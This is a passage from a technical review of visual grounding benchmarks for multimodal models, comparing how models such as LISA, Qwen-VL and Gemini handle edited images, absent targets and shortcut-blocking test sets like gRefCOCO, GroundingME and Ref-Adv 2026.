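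These are the results for the RefCOCO pairs, leaving out the team's own model, which it trained on pairs of this kind.

| Model | CMS, wrong words | CMS, object replaced | ΔIoU, wrong words | ΔIoU, object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
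| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On CMS, where higher is worse, seven of the eight models do worse when the picture changes than when the words do. LISA-7B scores 0.31 when the words change and 0.73 when the picture changes. The team concludes that errors driven by the picture are much more common than errors driven by the label, and that models rely on context instead of visual evidence.

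ΔIoU gives much weaker support. Seg-Zero, VisionReasoner and PixelLM-7B show the opposite pattern, with larger (better) values when the object has been replaced. Averaged over all models, including the team's own, ΔIoU is 0.417 for wrong words and 0.398 for replaced objects, whereas the corresponding CMS values are 0.40 and 0.62.

The two measures can disagree because they treat mask area outside the object differently. Both ΔIoU values for a model are measured from the same ordinary IoU, so Seg-Zero's figures mean that its IoU with the replacement was 0.09 lower than its IoU with the original object under the wrong words, yet its CMS went up. On a single item, that combination is possible only if the mask covers more area outside the object. Seg-Zero therefore probably marked other things in the edited pictures fairly often, which is a different error from mistaking the taxi for the bus.

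Object size also affects the averages. LISA-7B's CMS after a replacement is 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones. Part of this difference may come from the way CMS is calculated. It divides by the object's area, so a mask that spills over or lands on a bigger neighbour raises CMS far more when the object is small.

### Likeness or context

The replacement instructions called for a new object that was "similar in size and shape" to the old one and reasonable in the same place, such as another animal in a zoo. The most common swaps include elephant to giraffe and bowl to teapot. In one published example, the front zebra became a cow, and several models marked the cow when prompted for the "front zebra". They may have done so because a zebra was likely in that scene, because a cow looks more like a zebra than anything else in the picture, or because the word "front" still fits the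 cow.

Visual similarity can explain why the scores are poor in general, but it has more trouble explaining why they get worse after an edit. A cow and a zebra look about equally alike whichever one is in the picture, so a model fooled only by similarity should do equally badly when given "front cow" with the zebra picture. Something else must differ between the two tests. One candidate is the scene, which was photographed with a zebra in it.

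There are at least three other possible explanations. First, people wrote the original RefCOCO expressions, often carelessly, while a multimodal model wrote the new ones under strict instructions to be specific, so a vague human phrase may partly fit the replacement. Second, the edit may be incomplete and leave traces of the old object in the new one. Third, the training data of models trained on the RefCOCO family may include some of the same photographs with the same targets. HalluSegBench doesn't control for any of these. A useful control would regenerate the zebra in the same outline and check that models still find it.

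Two other designs better separate the effect of an object's appearance from that of its context. The first erases the object and fills the gap with background, leaving nothing that resembles it, so a model that still marks the spot must be using the surroundings or guessing. The second puts the object in a scene where it doesn't belong, so the object is still there to recognise and only the context is misleading.

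### Erasing the object

Erased-object tests use inpainting, in which a program removes a region of an image and fills it with plausible background. The 2023 benchmark *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* used an object detector on both versions of each picture to check that the rest of the scene had survived. It reports that 96.8% of the boxes detected in the edited pictures had a match in the original, meaning a box of the same class in nearly the same place.

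In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used erasure to select objects for a study of how models produce boxes. They erased each of 6,403 objects in COCO photographs and kept an object only if all three of their models identified it in the original and failed to identify it in the erased version, which left 2,248. This filter gives no error rate, because an object was discarded if any model either still identified it after erasure or missed it in the original. Splitting the 4,155 discarded objects by reason would have given the first direct measurement of how often these models find an erased object.

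For the objects that remained, the team blanked out the parts of the picture's internal representation that covered the target. InternVL3.5-8B's box score (the average success rate at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) fell from 72.6 to 11.3, but stayed at about 70 when a similar amount was blanked out at random. The box therefore depends on the object itself in these cases. Naming was more robust. When asked to list everything in the picture, the model still included the blanked-out object 33% of the time, against 83% before. Its remaining ability to name the object more likely comes from the image encoder than from the surroundings, because the filter had already removed objects that the models could identify from context alone. The encoder mixes information between neighbouring parts of a picture before the language model receives it.

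Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, asked questions about the colour, number, place or state of an object, once with the original photograph and once after removing the object by inpainting. On 120 hand-checked pairs, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 66.75% of the questions correctly. If all its errors were on the edited photographs, it described a missing object in about two thirds of those photographs.

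The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect when the object had been erased from a picture. Qwen3-VL-30B routes each word of the input to a few of its many sub-networks, and the classifier used only how the model routed the word that named the object. It distinguished erased from intact pictures with 98.5% accuracy on new examples. When the classifier flagged a question, the researchers repeated it with an instruction to check whether the object was there, and accuracy on the hand-checked pairs rose to 89.00%. Instructing the model only to look carefully helped less.

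If the model's own signals show that the dog is gone, its answer about the dog's colour follows the question's assumption rather than reflecting a failure of perception. But in this set-up every picture without the object has been edited, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect inpainting. It did worse on a second collection of erased objects, where it ranked a picture without the object above one with it 81% of the time, compared with 99.9% on the first. Testing it on pictures with something irrelevant erased would show how much of its performance comes from detecting editing traces.

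The image editor can introduce errors. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which erased objects from scenes to see how much each one mattered to a description, warns that an inpainting program fills the hole with what it predicts belongs there and may alter pixels outside it. The paper's main results held when the team repeated the edits with a second program of a different type. The risk is greater for tests of co-occurrence, because an image generator has learned the same regularities as the model under test and may well fill the space under a surfer's feet with something like a surfboard.

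A missing part is harder for a model to notice than a missing object, since a bicycle is more likely to have wheels than a beach is to have a surfboard. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) has 452 photographs from which an editor removed one essential part, each paired with its original. Multimodal models often report that the missing part is visible. The models answer questions about the part but don't have to mark it in the image.

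### Placing the object in an unusual scene

*Common Objects Out of Context* (COOCo) varies how well an object suits its surroundings. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) took COCO photographs without people or animals and replaced one object in each with others of similar real-world size, whose names were closely, moderately or barely related to the type of scene. In one office picture, a large piece of ham replaces the laptop. Six models received the coordinates of the object and had to name it.

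COOCo includes a control for the effect of inpainting, which HalluSegBench lacks. In 1,848 pictures, inpainting replaced the object with a new one of the same kind, such as a laptop with another laptop. Models named the new objects about as well as the originals, at roughly 80%, so inpainting alone doesn't lower the score.

Accuracy fell to about 50% when the new object suited the scene and to about 40% when it fit moderately or badly. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the new object suited the scene, and a poorer fit added only about ten points. The larger part of the drop may have little to do with context, because the replacement objects come from a much wider vocabulary than COCO's categories and the scoring rule is strict (it rejects "truck" for a car).

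The better evidence comes from adding visual noise. When noise partly hid the target, models still named it about half the time if it was the original kind of object, but almost never if it was a replacement. They seem to have guessed from the scene. When noise hid the surroundings instead, accuracy on objects that didn't fit the scene kept rising as the noise increased. The team also repeated some experiments on unedited photographs of real rooms where people had placed objects that didn't belong, and again found that fit with the scene mattered.

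In COOCo, a model names the object in a given box, whereas in grounding it finds the box for a given name. The results make it plausible that a model asked to mark the ham would overlook it, and that one asked to mark the laptop would mark a blurred shape on the desk, but COOCo tests neither. Its photographs could be reused to test both by giving the model the word and asking for the box, since each already has a known object in a known place.

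### Expressions that match nothing

Editing pictures is slow and can leave traces. A similar test can be done on an unedited photograph with a no-target expression, one that matches nothing in the image. Liu, Ding and Jiang (2023), in *GRES*, introduced these expressions to the RefCOCO family with gRefCOCO, which has 278,232 expressions for 19,994 photographs. Of the expressions, 32,202 match nothing and 80,022 match several objects.

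At first, the annotators wrote expressions that were too easy, using "dog" for every photograph without a dog. The team then required no-target expressions to relate to the picture, so "the kid in blue" is allowed when there are children but none wears blue. Annotators who were stuck could borrow a misleading expression from another photograph.

The dataset has two scores. N-acc is the share of no-target expressions for which the model marks nothing, and T-acc is the share of ordinary expressions for which it marks something. Both are needed because a model that never marks anything has a perfect N-acc. Several segmentation models trained on gRefCOCO, including its no-target expressions, had a T-acc of about 96% and an N-acc between 41% and 56% on the validation set. The best was the team's own model, which has a separate component for deciding whether a target exists. It failed, for example,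 on "man in gray shirt sitting on bed" for a photograph of a man in a grey shirt sitting on a chair close to the bed.

The model made that error by accepting a match on most of the words, which has little to do with co-occurrence in the scene. The image contains a bed and a seated man in a grey shirt. No-target expressions written under rules like gRefCOCO's mainly test this kind of partial matching, while erased objects test reliance on the surroundings, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

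*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, December 2025) makes it much harder for models to avoid partial matching. It contains 1,005 difficult items, 201 of which form a rejection category. The photographs are crowded, and half of the descriptions run to 40 words or more. For the rejection items, annotators introduced an error into the description of an object's appearance, parts, text or state. The prompt requires every detail to be accurate and instructs the model to output a null box if nothing matches.

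With written reasoning switched off, 16 of the 25 models scored 0% on the rejection items, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 7.0%. Reasoning helped the models a little, raising Qwen3-VL-32B from 0% to 9.5% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 0% to 5.5%. People did far better, correctly judging 91% of a sample of 100 descriptions, about half of which were false.

One of the larger model's reasoning texts shows how it went wrong. The description was of a light-haired boy in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the photograph showed a light-haired boy in a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. The model listed both discrepancies, wrote that the description "might have an error", and boxed the boy because he was the only light-haired child in a white shirt. A person might do the same for a friend who had misremembered the clothes, but the prompt had ruled this out.

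### Boxes for people who aren't there

*KnowDR-REC* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model marks with its answers about the same kind of item. It pairs each of 1,042 Wikipedia photographs, all showing at least four people, with a description that identifies one person through outside knowledge, in the style of "the 2022 Nobel laureate in Physics". To make false descriptions, Jin, Wu and colleagues split each true one into a subject, a relation, an object and a date, changed one element, and checked that the result fitted nobody in the photograph. They also paired some descriptions with unrelated photographs.

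In the first test, the team gave the model a false description and asked for a box as usual. In the second, the team asked the model to say yes or no to whether the person described was in the image, using equal numbers of true and false descriptions.

| Model | False descriptions that got a box | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 79.4% |
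| Grok-2 Vision | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 70.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.7% | 51.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a box for 79.3% of the false descriptions, but it answered 82.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Since half of those questions used false descriptions, it must have rejected at least 64% of the false ones, even if it got every true one right. If both tests used the same false descriptions, then for at least 43% of them the model answered that the person wasn't there and also drew a box around someone. The three Qwen models, however, had yes-or-no accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they may not have detected the mismatch at all.

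Jin and colleagues also asked the models to name the person before marking them. Qwen-VL-Max's box was correct 80.4% of the time when it named the right person, and still 59.0% when it named the wrong one. The figures were 46.2% and 32.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 86.4% and 46.9% for the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each photograph showed at least four people, so a random choice would be right at most a quarter of the time.

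The false descriptions gave a similar result. When Qwen-VL-Plus drew a box for one, the box fell on the person in the original, true description 59.6% of the time, not far below its 64.6% on true descriptions. The 59.6% must be a share of the boxes drawn, because the model drew one for only 52.5% of the false descriptions, so the share of all false descriptions is about 31%. The team speculates from these patterns that models have memorised which person goes with which photograph, but the experiments don't test this.

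There are simpler explanations. The team searched Wikipedia for photographs of each named person, who is usually in the middle or in front in such photographs. A model that marks the most prominent person would score well with any name or none, as image-only models did on RefCOCOg. A model may also get the name wrong but still have the right clues. If it mistakes one goalkeeper for another, it will still look for the goalkeeper. Similarly, a description with one altered date still fits the original person better than anyone else. Models may also have memorized the photographs, since Wikipedia's images are very likely in their training data. Replacing every description with "the person" would measure the effect of prominence, and using photographs taken after the models were trained would rule out memorization.

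The memory account doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in any case. When the model drew a box for a false description, the box fell on the original person only 1.0% of the time. That rate is also too low for a model that marks the most prominent person. The boxes may have surrounded other people, or they may have been placeholders returned because the prompt required an answer. Checking the coordinates would show which explanation is right.

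### Did the model have to mark something?

A model may mark an absent object, whatever the scene contains, because its training always included a target and the prompt asks for a box. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every training item has a target, even a random box will sometimes overlap it and earn some reward, while an answer of "none" is always wrong, so the best policy is never to abstain. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept drawing boxes even when the prompt told it to answer "None" for missing objects, and that it rejected only 6.4% of the no-target expressions in gRefCOCO's validation set.

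The models tested in HalluSegBench may also tend to treat the named object as present. HalluSegBench ran three of them on a test of whether an expression's object is in the picture, and LISA-7B, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner scored 51.36%, 51.37% and 51.41%. Three models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, and a model that always treats the object as present would score about this much if half the expressions were false. LISA-7B's CMS of 0.31 for wrong words therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it abstained on two thirds of them, since a model that always marks a region of the right size in the wrong place scores 0.33.

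So the habit is real and accounts for many of the errors. The Gemini results in KnowDR-REC support this, as do the reasoning text in GroundingME and Qwen3-VL-30B's descriptions of erased objects, which continued until it was told to check. But the habit can't explain all the errors. The models that Liu and colleagues tested were trained on no-target expressions and still marked something for 44 to 59% of them, although only 12% of gRefCOCO's expressions have no target, so training favoured marking something. SESAME-7B was also trained on false expressions and identifies them much better than LISA does, yet its CMS more than doubles when the object is replaced.

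Newer models can reject a description that matches nothing in the image, but only when the mismatch is obvious. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B rejected 77.2% of the no-target expressions in gRefCOCO's validation set and none of the false descriptions in GroundingME. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B rejected 65.7% and 0%, respectively. Prompts may explain some of this difference, but GroundingME reports a similar contrast. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 30.5% of the false expressions that the team made by altering those in RefCOCOg, and none of GroundingME's harder ones. After the team fine-tuned it on a mixture of true and false expressions, it still rejected at most 27.9% of the harder ones. The main problem seems to be that these models accept a close match, rather than that they cannot answer "none".

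To measure how much of a model's marking comes from context, a tester needs to ask for two absent objects in the same picture. In the photograph with the surfboard erased, one request is for "the surfboard" and the other for "the microscope", which was never there and doesn't suit the scene. A model that always marks something will mark both equally often. A model that relies on co-occurrence will mark the surfboard more often, and its box will tend to lie under the rider's feet. If a model marks the surfboard in 70% of such pictures and the microscope in 65%, context accounts for about 5 percentage points. If it marks the microscope in only 10%, context accounts for about 60.

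Evaluators should run the same items with two prompts, one that demands a box and one that allows "none", and compare the results to measure the prompt's effect. The test also needs photographs in which the target object remains but something else, such as a gull, has been erased. If a model answers "none" for these photographs, it is either reacting to the editing or answering "none" too readily.

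Khayatan and colleagues came close to this comparison by asking yes-or-no questions about plausible and random absent objects. They found a large gap between the two for LLaVA-1.5 and a small one for Qwen2-VL. None of the grounding studies here made the comparison with boxes or masks. HalluSegBench could easily be extended to do so, since each of its edited pictures needs only one more expression, for an object that appears in neither the original nor the edited version and that the scene doesn't suggest.

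## Test sets built to block shortcuts

Some researchers test models on existing benchmarks with the phrases scrambled or objects erased. Others have built new test sets in which the known shortcuts should fail, so a model's ordinary score tests for reliance on them. Most of these sets use one or more of five design choices.

| Design choice | Shortcut it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
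| Computer-drawn scenes with controlled statistics | Favouring categories or positions that are often targets | Whether the skill carries over to photographs |
| Extra images with similar objects | Picking the prominent object, or reading only the noun | Which categories tend to be targets |
| Edited expressions or images with no target | Always marking something | Traces of the editing |
| More objects of the target's category in one photograph | Reading only the noun | Matching the noun and one striking detail |
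| Expressions cut to the necessary details | Matching any one of several sufficient details | Habits of the writer |

### Sets from before 2025

Computer-drawn scenes give the most control. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) pairs each drawing of simple solid shapes with ten expressions written by a program. The program initially used an inherited rule that allowed a shortcut. It gave an object's colour, material, size and shape each an even chance of being mentioned, so it named at least two of them 11 times out of 16. Few objects in a scene fitted such a description, so a model could find the target from these details and skip the rest of the expression. The revised program first chooses at random how many objects should fit the details, then picks a combination that fits that number.

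Ordinals were hardest for the models of the time. One segmentation model reached an IoU of 0.91 on simple descriptions without an ordinal and 0.27 on those with one.

*Cops-Ref* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) returned to photographs, using a collection whose annotators had recorded the objects, attributes and relations in each picture. A program turned these records into expressions such as "The apple that is not red". At test time the model had to search 13 photographs at once. One contained the target, and the other twelve were of four kinds: those with no object of the target's category, those with objects of the same category, those with objects of the same category and attributes, and those with the same objects in different relations. Each expression had an average of 262.5 candidate boxes.

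The accuracy of a simple model called GroundeR fell from 75.7% on the target's own photograph to 19.1% on all thirteen. An image-only version fell from 27.1% to 2.2%, but the extra photographs did not remove its shortcut. They added many more wrong boxes, which lowered chance from 6.6% to 0.4%, so the image-only model went from about four times chance to about five times. Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage to categories such as "woman" and "shirt", which are frequent in both the training and the test data.

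GroundeR scored 60.2% with three extra photographs that lacked the target's category, and 38.5% with three that contained it. Chance accuracy was nearly the same in both cases (1.7% and 1.8%), so the 22-point difference comes from the similarity of the added objects, not their number.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FineCops-Ref*, graded expressions by how much of the expression a model needs to find the target. At level 1, the target is the only object of its category. At level 2, another object shares its category, and one attribute or relation tells them apart. At level 3, telling them apart takes at least two. A detector, MM-GDINO-L, scored 85.1% at level 1 and about 43% at the other two levels. The multimodal model CogVLM scored lower at level 1, with 74.6%, but higher at levels 2 and 3, with 62.5% and 57.1%.

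FineCops-Ref also includes false expressions, made by replacing or swapping words, and false images, made with an image editor. A model passes a pair of one true and one false item if its most confident box across both is the correct box for the true item. CogVLM found the target for 64.7% of the true expressions but passed only 46.7% of the pairs with a false expression.

### Building Ref-Adv 2026

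Ref-Adv 2026 combines hard distractors with longer expressions meant to contain only necessary details. Dong and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write a complete expression in one step, but it tended to include too many details, several of which were enough on their own to find the target. They then split the work into four stages, which are easiest to follow using the street photograph with the three men.

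1. They kept photographs from COCO and OpenImages with at least three objects of one category, and drew a number on each of these objects.
2. GPT-4o picked out the two objects that were most alike, here the men with umbrellas. It listed what set this pair apart from the rest (holding an umbrella) and what set the two apart from each other (the umbrella's colour).
3. GPT-4o combined these details into an expression. It could describe the target directly, as in "the man with the red umbrella", or deny something about the look-alike, as in "the man whose umbrella isn't black".
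4. Three annotators checked the result. Each tried to find the target in the unnumbered photograph, then saw the correct box and could reconsider before giving a verdict on the item.

The team kept an item only if all three annotators approved it, and 18.7% of the model-written expressions passed. If the annotators had judged independently, each would have approved about 57% of the items, since 0.57 cubed is about 0.19. Annotators also wrote some expressions themselves.

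A filter this strict should leave few obvious errors, but it also favours photographs that people find clear. The annotators' first attempts, made before they saw the box, would have provided a human score to compare with the models' scores, but the paper's main results don't include one.

### Scores on Ref-Adv 2026

Multimodal models that score over 90% on RefCOCO mostly score between 50% and 60% on Ref-Adv 2026.

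| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing a numbered mark | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 59.1 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.1 | 58.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing a numbered mark | 40.8 | 45.2 |

GPT-4o led, but it also wrote most of the expressions, so familiarity with its own way of describing things may have helped it considerably. It wrote them from photographs with numbered objects and took the test by choosing among numbered marks. That answer format alone doesn't help much, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it too and came last.

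Written reasoning helps most models on Ref-Adv 2026, but Dong and colleagues found that it helps little on the RefCOCO family. They attribute the difference to the heavier reasoning that Ref-Adv 2026 requires.

The team released 1,142 of the items as Ref-Adv-s, and most later scores come from this subset. Models trained to reason at length do much better on it than models only told to reason. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 44.0% answering directly, 52.1% when the prompt asked for reasoning, and 64.1% in the version trained to reason. The highest score in the paper is 68.0%, from the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but the 27-billion-parameter version reached 67.3%. With 1,142 items, the margin of error is nearly three points either way, so the larger size no longer seems to help.

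Scores on the subset shouldn't be compared with scores on the full set, because the subset isn't representative of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 49.3% on the full set and 39.3% on the subset, while the 72B model scores 54% on both. Reasoning before answering raises the 72B model's score by 4.2 points on the full set but lowers it by 1.6 points on the subset.

More distractors make the subset harder. Qwen3.5-397B scored 70.1% with two or three distractors, 67.9% with four to six and 56.6% with seven or more. Guessing would produce some of that drop. Suppose a model correctly resolves 55% of the references regardless of the number of distractors, and picks at random among the objects of the category for the rest. It would score about 68% with two or three distractors and 60% with eight, which accounts for 8 of the 13.5 points. Only 129 items have seven or more distractors, so the remaining drop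 could be partly noise.

Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, tested models released later in the year on the same subset.

| Model | Ref-Adv-s, Acc@0.5 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 60.0 |
| Nemotron-Omni-30B | 51.5 |
| FORUM (Qwen3.6, Gemma-4 and Nemotron combined) | 69.8 |

Their score for Qwen3.5-27B is three points below the one from Dong and colleagues, which indicates how much the prompt and settings can matter. Qwen3.6 scored 87.8% on the RefCOCO+ validation set, still about 23 points higher than on the new benchmark.

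FORUM collects one box from each of three models, picks the place where most of the boxes fall, and returns one of the boxes there. It works because models from different developers make partly different mistakes, though they share many of them. The three models miss 34.9%, 35.3% and 48.5% of the items. If their errors were unrelated, all three would miss the same item about 6% of the time, but they do so 21.8% of the time.

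A shortcut common to all three models would produce this result, but so would very small targets or errors in the answer key. When Sato and colleagues combined a different set of three models, the answer was right in 85% of the cases where all three marked the same place. The other 15% are most worth checking by eye, because either all three models marked the same distractor or the recorded box is wrong.

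### InstanceBench and several expressions for one object

A model might find an object from a single expression by luck. Li and colleagues therefore gave each target in InstanceBench at least two expressions that rely on different clues, and counted how often a model found it from both. The set has 25,077 expressions for 9,264 objects in 6,194 photographs from COCO and OpenImages.

For each photograph, GPT-5.5 listed which of nine kinds of clue could identify the target, such as an ordinal, a relation to another object, or the exclusion of other candidates. A separate program picked two kinds from the list, favouring the rarer ones, and GPT-5.5 wrote an expression for each. Its instructions prohibited any extra word that would identify the target without the chosen clue. If the only woman in a group wears red, the expression is "the person in red", because "woman" would make the colour unnecessary.

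Two people then reviewed every target in turn. They rejected only 6.3%, whereas 81.3% of model-written expressions failed Ref-Adv's check. The rate was lower partly because the reviewers could repair an expression instead of discarding it, and people wrote 40.4% of the released expressions.

InstanceBench also includes a human accuracy score, which Ref-Adv 2026 lacks. Two annotators who had not seen the items before chose the target from the marked candidates for 300 expressions, with accuracies of 95.3% and 98.3%.

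SAMTok, the best of 22 segmentation models, had a mean IoU of 67.1%. With success defined as an IoU of at least 0.7, it succeeded on 71.2% of single expressions and on both expressions for 59.6% of objects. It would get both right for about 51% of objects if success with one expression were unrelated to success with the other, and about 71% if the two always went together. The actual rate lies between these, consistent with the weak link between different clues that the team's consistency index showed.

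Li and colleagues also tested general multimodal models. Qwen3.8-27B drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 81.4% of expressions. When the team numbered the candidates and asked models to pick one, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 76.3% of the time, about 20 points below the two annotators. Numbering may have hurt the models, though, because Qwen3.8 scored only 66.1% in that format, compared with 81.4% when it drew its own boxes.

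The evaluation program distinguishes choosing the wrong object from outlining the right one poorly by comparing each predicted mask with every recorded object in the target's category. It divides the shared area by the square root of the product of the two areas, and assigns the mask to the best match if that match is clear. In 73% to 81% of failures on relational expressions, the mask marked something other than the target or was too ambiguous to assign to any object.

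### Does a lower score mean shortcuts?

Dong and colleagues read the drop from RefCOCO to Ref-Adv 2026 as revealing a reliance on shortcuts as well as gaps in visual reasoning. The scores alone can't tell these apart. Suppose a model works out a share *r* of the references properly, and for the rest falls back on a shortcut that is right with probability *g*:

score = r + (1 − r) × g

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 92.7% on RefCOCO and 58.3% on Ref-Adv 2026. Two very different accounts fit these scores exactly:

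| Account | r on RefCOCO | g on RefCOCO | r on Ref-Adv 2026 | g on Ref-Adv 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Adv took away shortcuts | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Ref-Adv set harder problems | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

If shortcuts explain the drop in accuracy, the model never interpreted more than 45% of the expressions correctly, and shortcuts inflated its RefCOCO score. If difficulty explains it, the model interpreted 90% of RefCOCO's expressions correctly and then did worse on harder ones. Both probably contribute. The drop alone doesn't separate them, because a new test set changes many things besides the shortcuts, but the tests with altered expressions help to narrow it down.

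Test sets also differ in object size. The smallest targets in Ref-Adv 2026 are far smaller than those in RefCOCO. In OpenRef, the benchmark that *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) introduces, 73.1% of the targets cover less than 1% of the image. Small targets are harder to see and harder to box accurately. On a 1000 by 1000 grid, a box shifted by 20 units both horizontally and vertically has an IoU of 0.82 with a target 400 units wide and high, but 0.47 with one 100 units wide and high. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct and the second as wrong, although the model chose the right object both times.

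The choice of photographs also affects scores, even when the test is built the same way. Li and colleagues applied one set of rules to both halves of InstanceBench, but SAMTok identified the target from both of its expressions for 75.3% of the objects from COCO and 43.7% of those from OpenImages. The segmentation models had trained on COCO photographs, and the two halves also differ in their object categories, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to either familiarity or difficulty.

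Rephrasing an expression can change a model's score even when the image, the target and the stated facts stay the same. FineCops-Ref generated its expressions from templates and then used GPT-3.5 to rewrite them. CogVLM scored 71.2% on the templates and 64.7% on the rewritten versions. The rewritten versions may be harder to follow, or the templates may have offered a shortcut by always naming the target first.

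The answer format may also lower scores. *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write expressions for crowded, high-resolution photographs, with boxes from the detector Grounding DINO. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.6% on its items with a target, but 51.9% on Ref-Adv 2026 without written reasoning. Given the higher score on Ref-Adv, the model more likely misunderstood how to write the coordinates than failed to find nine in ten targets.

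Scores on different parts of the same benchmark are hard to compare. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.6% on expressions that describe an attribute and 68.9% on those that depend on a relation. The gap doesn't necessarily show a weakness with relations, because the relation targets are smaller (6.2% of the image on average, compared with 10.8% for attribute targets) and the relation expressions are about 50% longer.

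### Matched comparisons

InstanceBench is the best example of how to block shortcuts. Li and colleagues matched expressions with ordinals to expressions with superlatives on features such as target size and expression length, and they matched two kinds of relation in the same way. The gaps below are in mean IoU.

| Comparison | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinals below superlatives such as "leftmost" | 16 to 28 points | 10 to 26 points |
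| Relations to several objects below relations to one | 7 to 10 points | 2 to 3 points |

The ranges cover four models. The matched figures use only spatial relations to one object for comparison, which is a slightly narrower group than in the unmatched figures. After matching, most of the gap for ordinals remains, but the gap for relations to several objects becomes small enough to be chance, so most of that gap came from smaller targets, longer phrases or more crowded scenes. The evidence therefore supports a weakness only on ordinals, though a researcher who skipped matching would have reported both.

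Matching of this kind identifies what is difficult. To detect a shortcut, the matched items must differ in whether the shortcut gives the right answer. For example, a test could use photographs of two men of about the same size and record which one the model marks when the expression is only "the man". One writer would then describe each man with the same kind of clue in about the same number of words. If the model finds the man it already favoured 75% of the time and the other 45% of the time, its preference determines many of its answers. A model that finds each man 60% of the time has the same overall score of 60%, but its errors come from the difficulty of the items, not from the shortcut.

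People should take the same test, because the man the model favours may also be easier to describe or to see. If people find both men equally often, that is much less likely to explain the model's preference.

### New regularities

The rules used to build a test set can create new shortcuts. In Cops-Ref, expressions with an ordinal were the easiest kind, although ordinals were the hardest in CLEVR-Ref+ and among the hardest in InstanceBench. This may be because the program that wrote the Cops-Ref expressions added details to rule out similar objects in the extra photographs, as in "The first glass from the left that is red". A model may be able to find that glass by its color without counting, so an expression labeled "ordinal" may not test whether a model understands order.

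Text written by language models has its own telltale patterns. FineCops-Ref tested for them by giving a text-only grammar model pairs of true and false expressions without the images. The model picked the true one 54.6% of the time, and 50.2%, about chance, after GPT-3.5 had rewritten the expressions. This check takes very little effort, and any test set with edited expressions should report it.

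In the public subset of Ref-Adv 2026, where 40% of the expressions contain a negation, Sato and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 scored 57.5% on expressions with a negation and 48.7% on the others, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This is surprising because negation is rare in the RefCOCO family. The model may handle negation well, but some negations may only restate a positive detail, so a model can ignore them.

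InstanceBench's ban on words that give the target away could also become a clue. If the writer avoids "woman" whenever the target is the only woman, then "person" may be a sign that the target is the only man or woman. A model could learn this only by training on InstanceBench or on data from the same pipeline, but the team has released such data for training.

Ref-Adv 2026 has a similar weak point, since its targets usually belong to the pair of objects that GPT-4o judged most alike. With four distractors, a random pick among the same-category objects is right one time in five, but a random pick between the two look-alikes is right up to half the time. The test with "the one" can't rule this out, because it measures the preferences of models that haven't trained on the set. Training an image-only model on part of the set and testing it on the rest, rotating the parts as Brown and colleagues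 did for question answering, would show whether the weak point is real.

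## What a score on the standard benchmarks shows

Most grounding papers still report scores on the RefCOCO family, and many claims of progress rest on those scores alone. Each score is an average over items that differ widely in how much of the expression a model needs to answer correctly. Interpreting a score therefore starts with working out which items dominate the average.

### What the average hides

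ViLBERT scored 83.63% on the RefCOCOg test set. Akula and colleagues also scored it separately on Ref-Easy, the items that people could solve from scrambled words, and on Ref-Hard, the rest. Ref-Easy makes up 83.7% of the test set and Ref-Hard 16.3%, so the overall score should be

0.837 × 85.93 + 0.163 × 72.00 = 71.92 + 11.74 = 83.66

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. A new model that gained 5 points on Ref-Hard and nothing on Ref-Easy would raise the total by only 0.8. Even a perfect score on Ref-Hard would add just 4.6 points, while a gain of 5 points on Ref-Easy adds 4.2. Ref-Hard probably omits some items that people solved by lucky guessing, but if a third of the test set needed word order, 5 points there would still add only 1.7.

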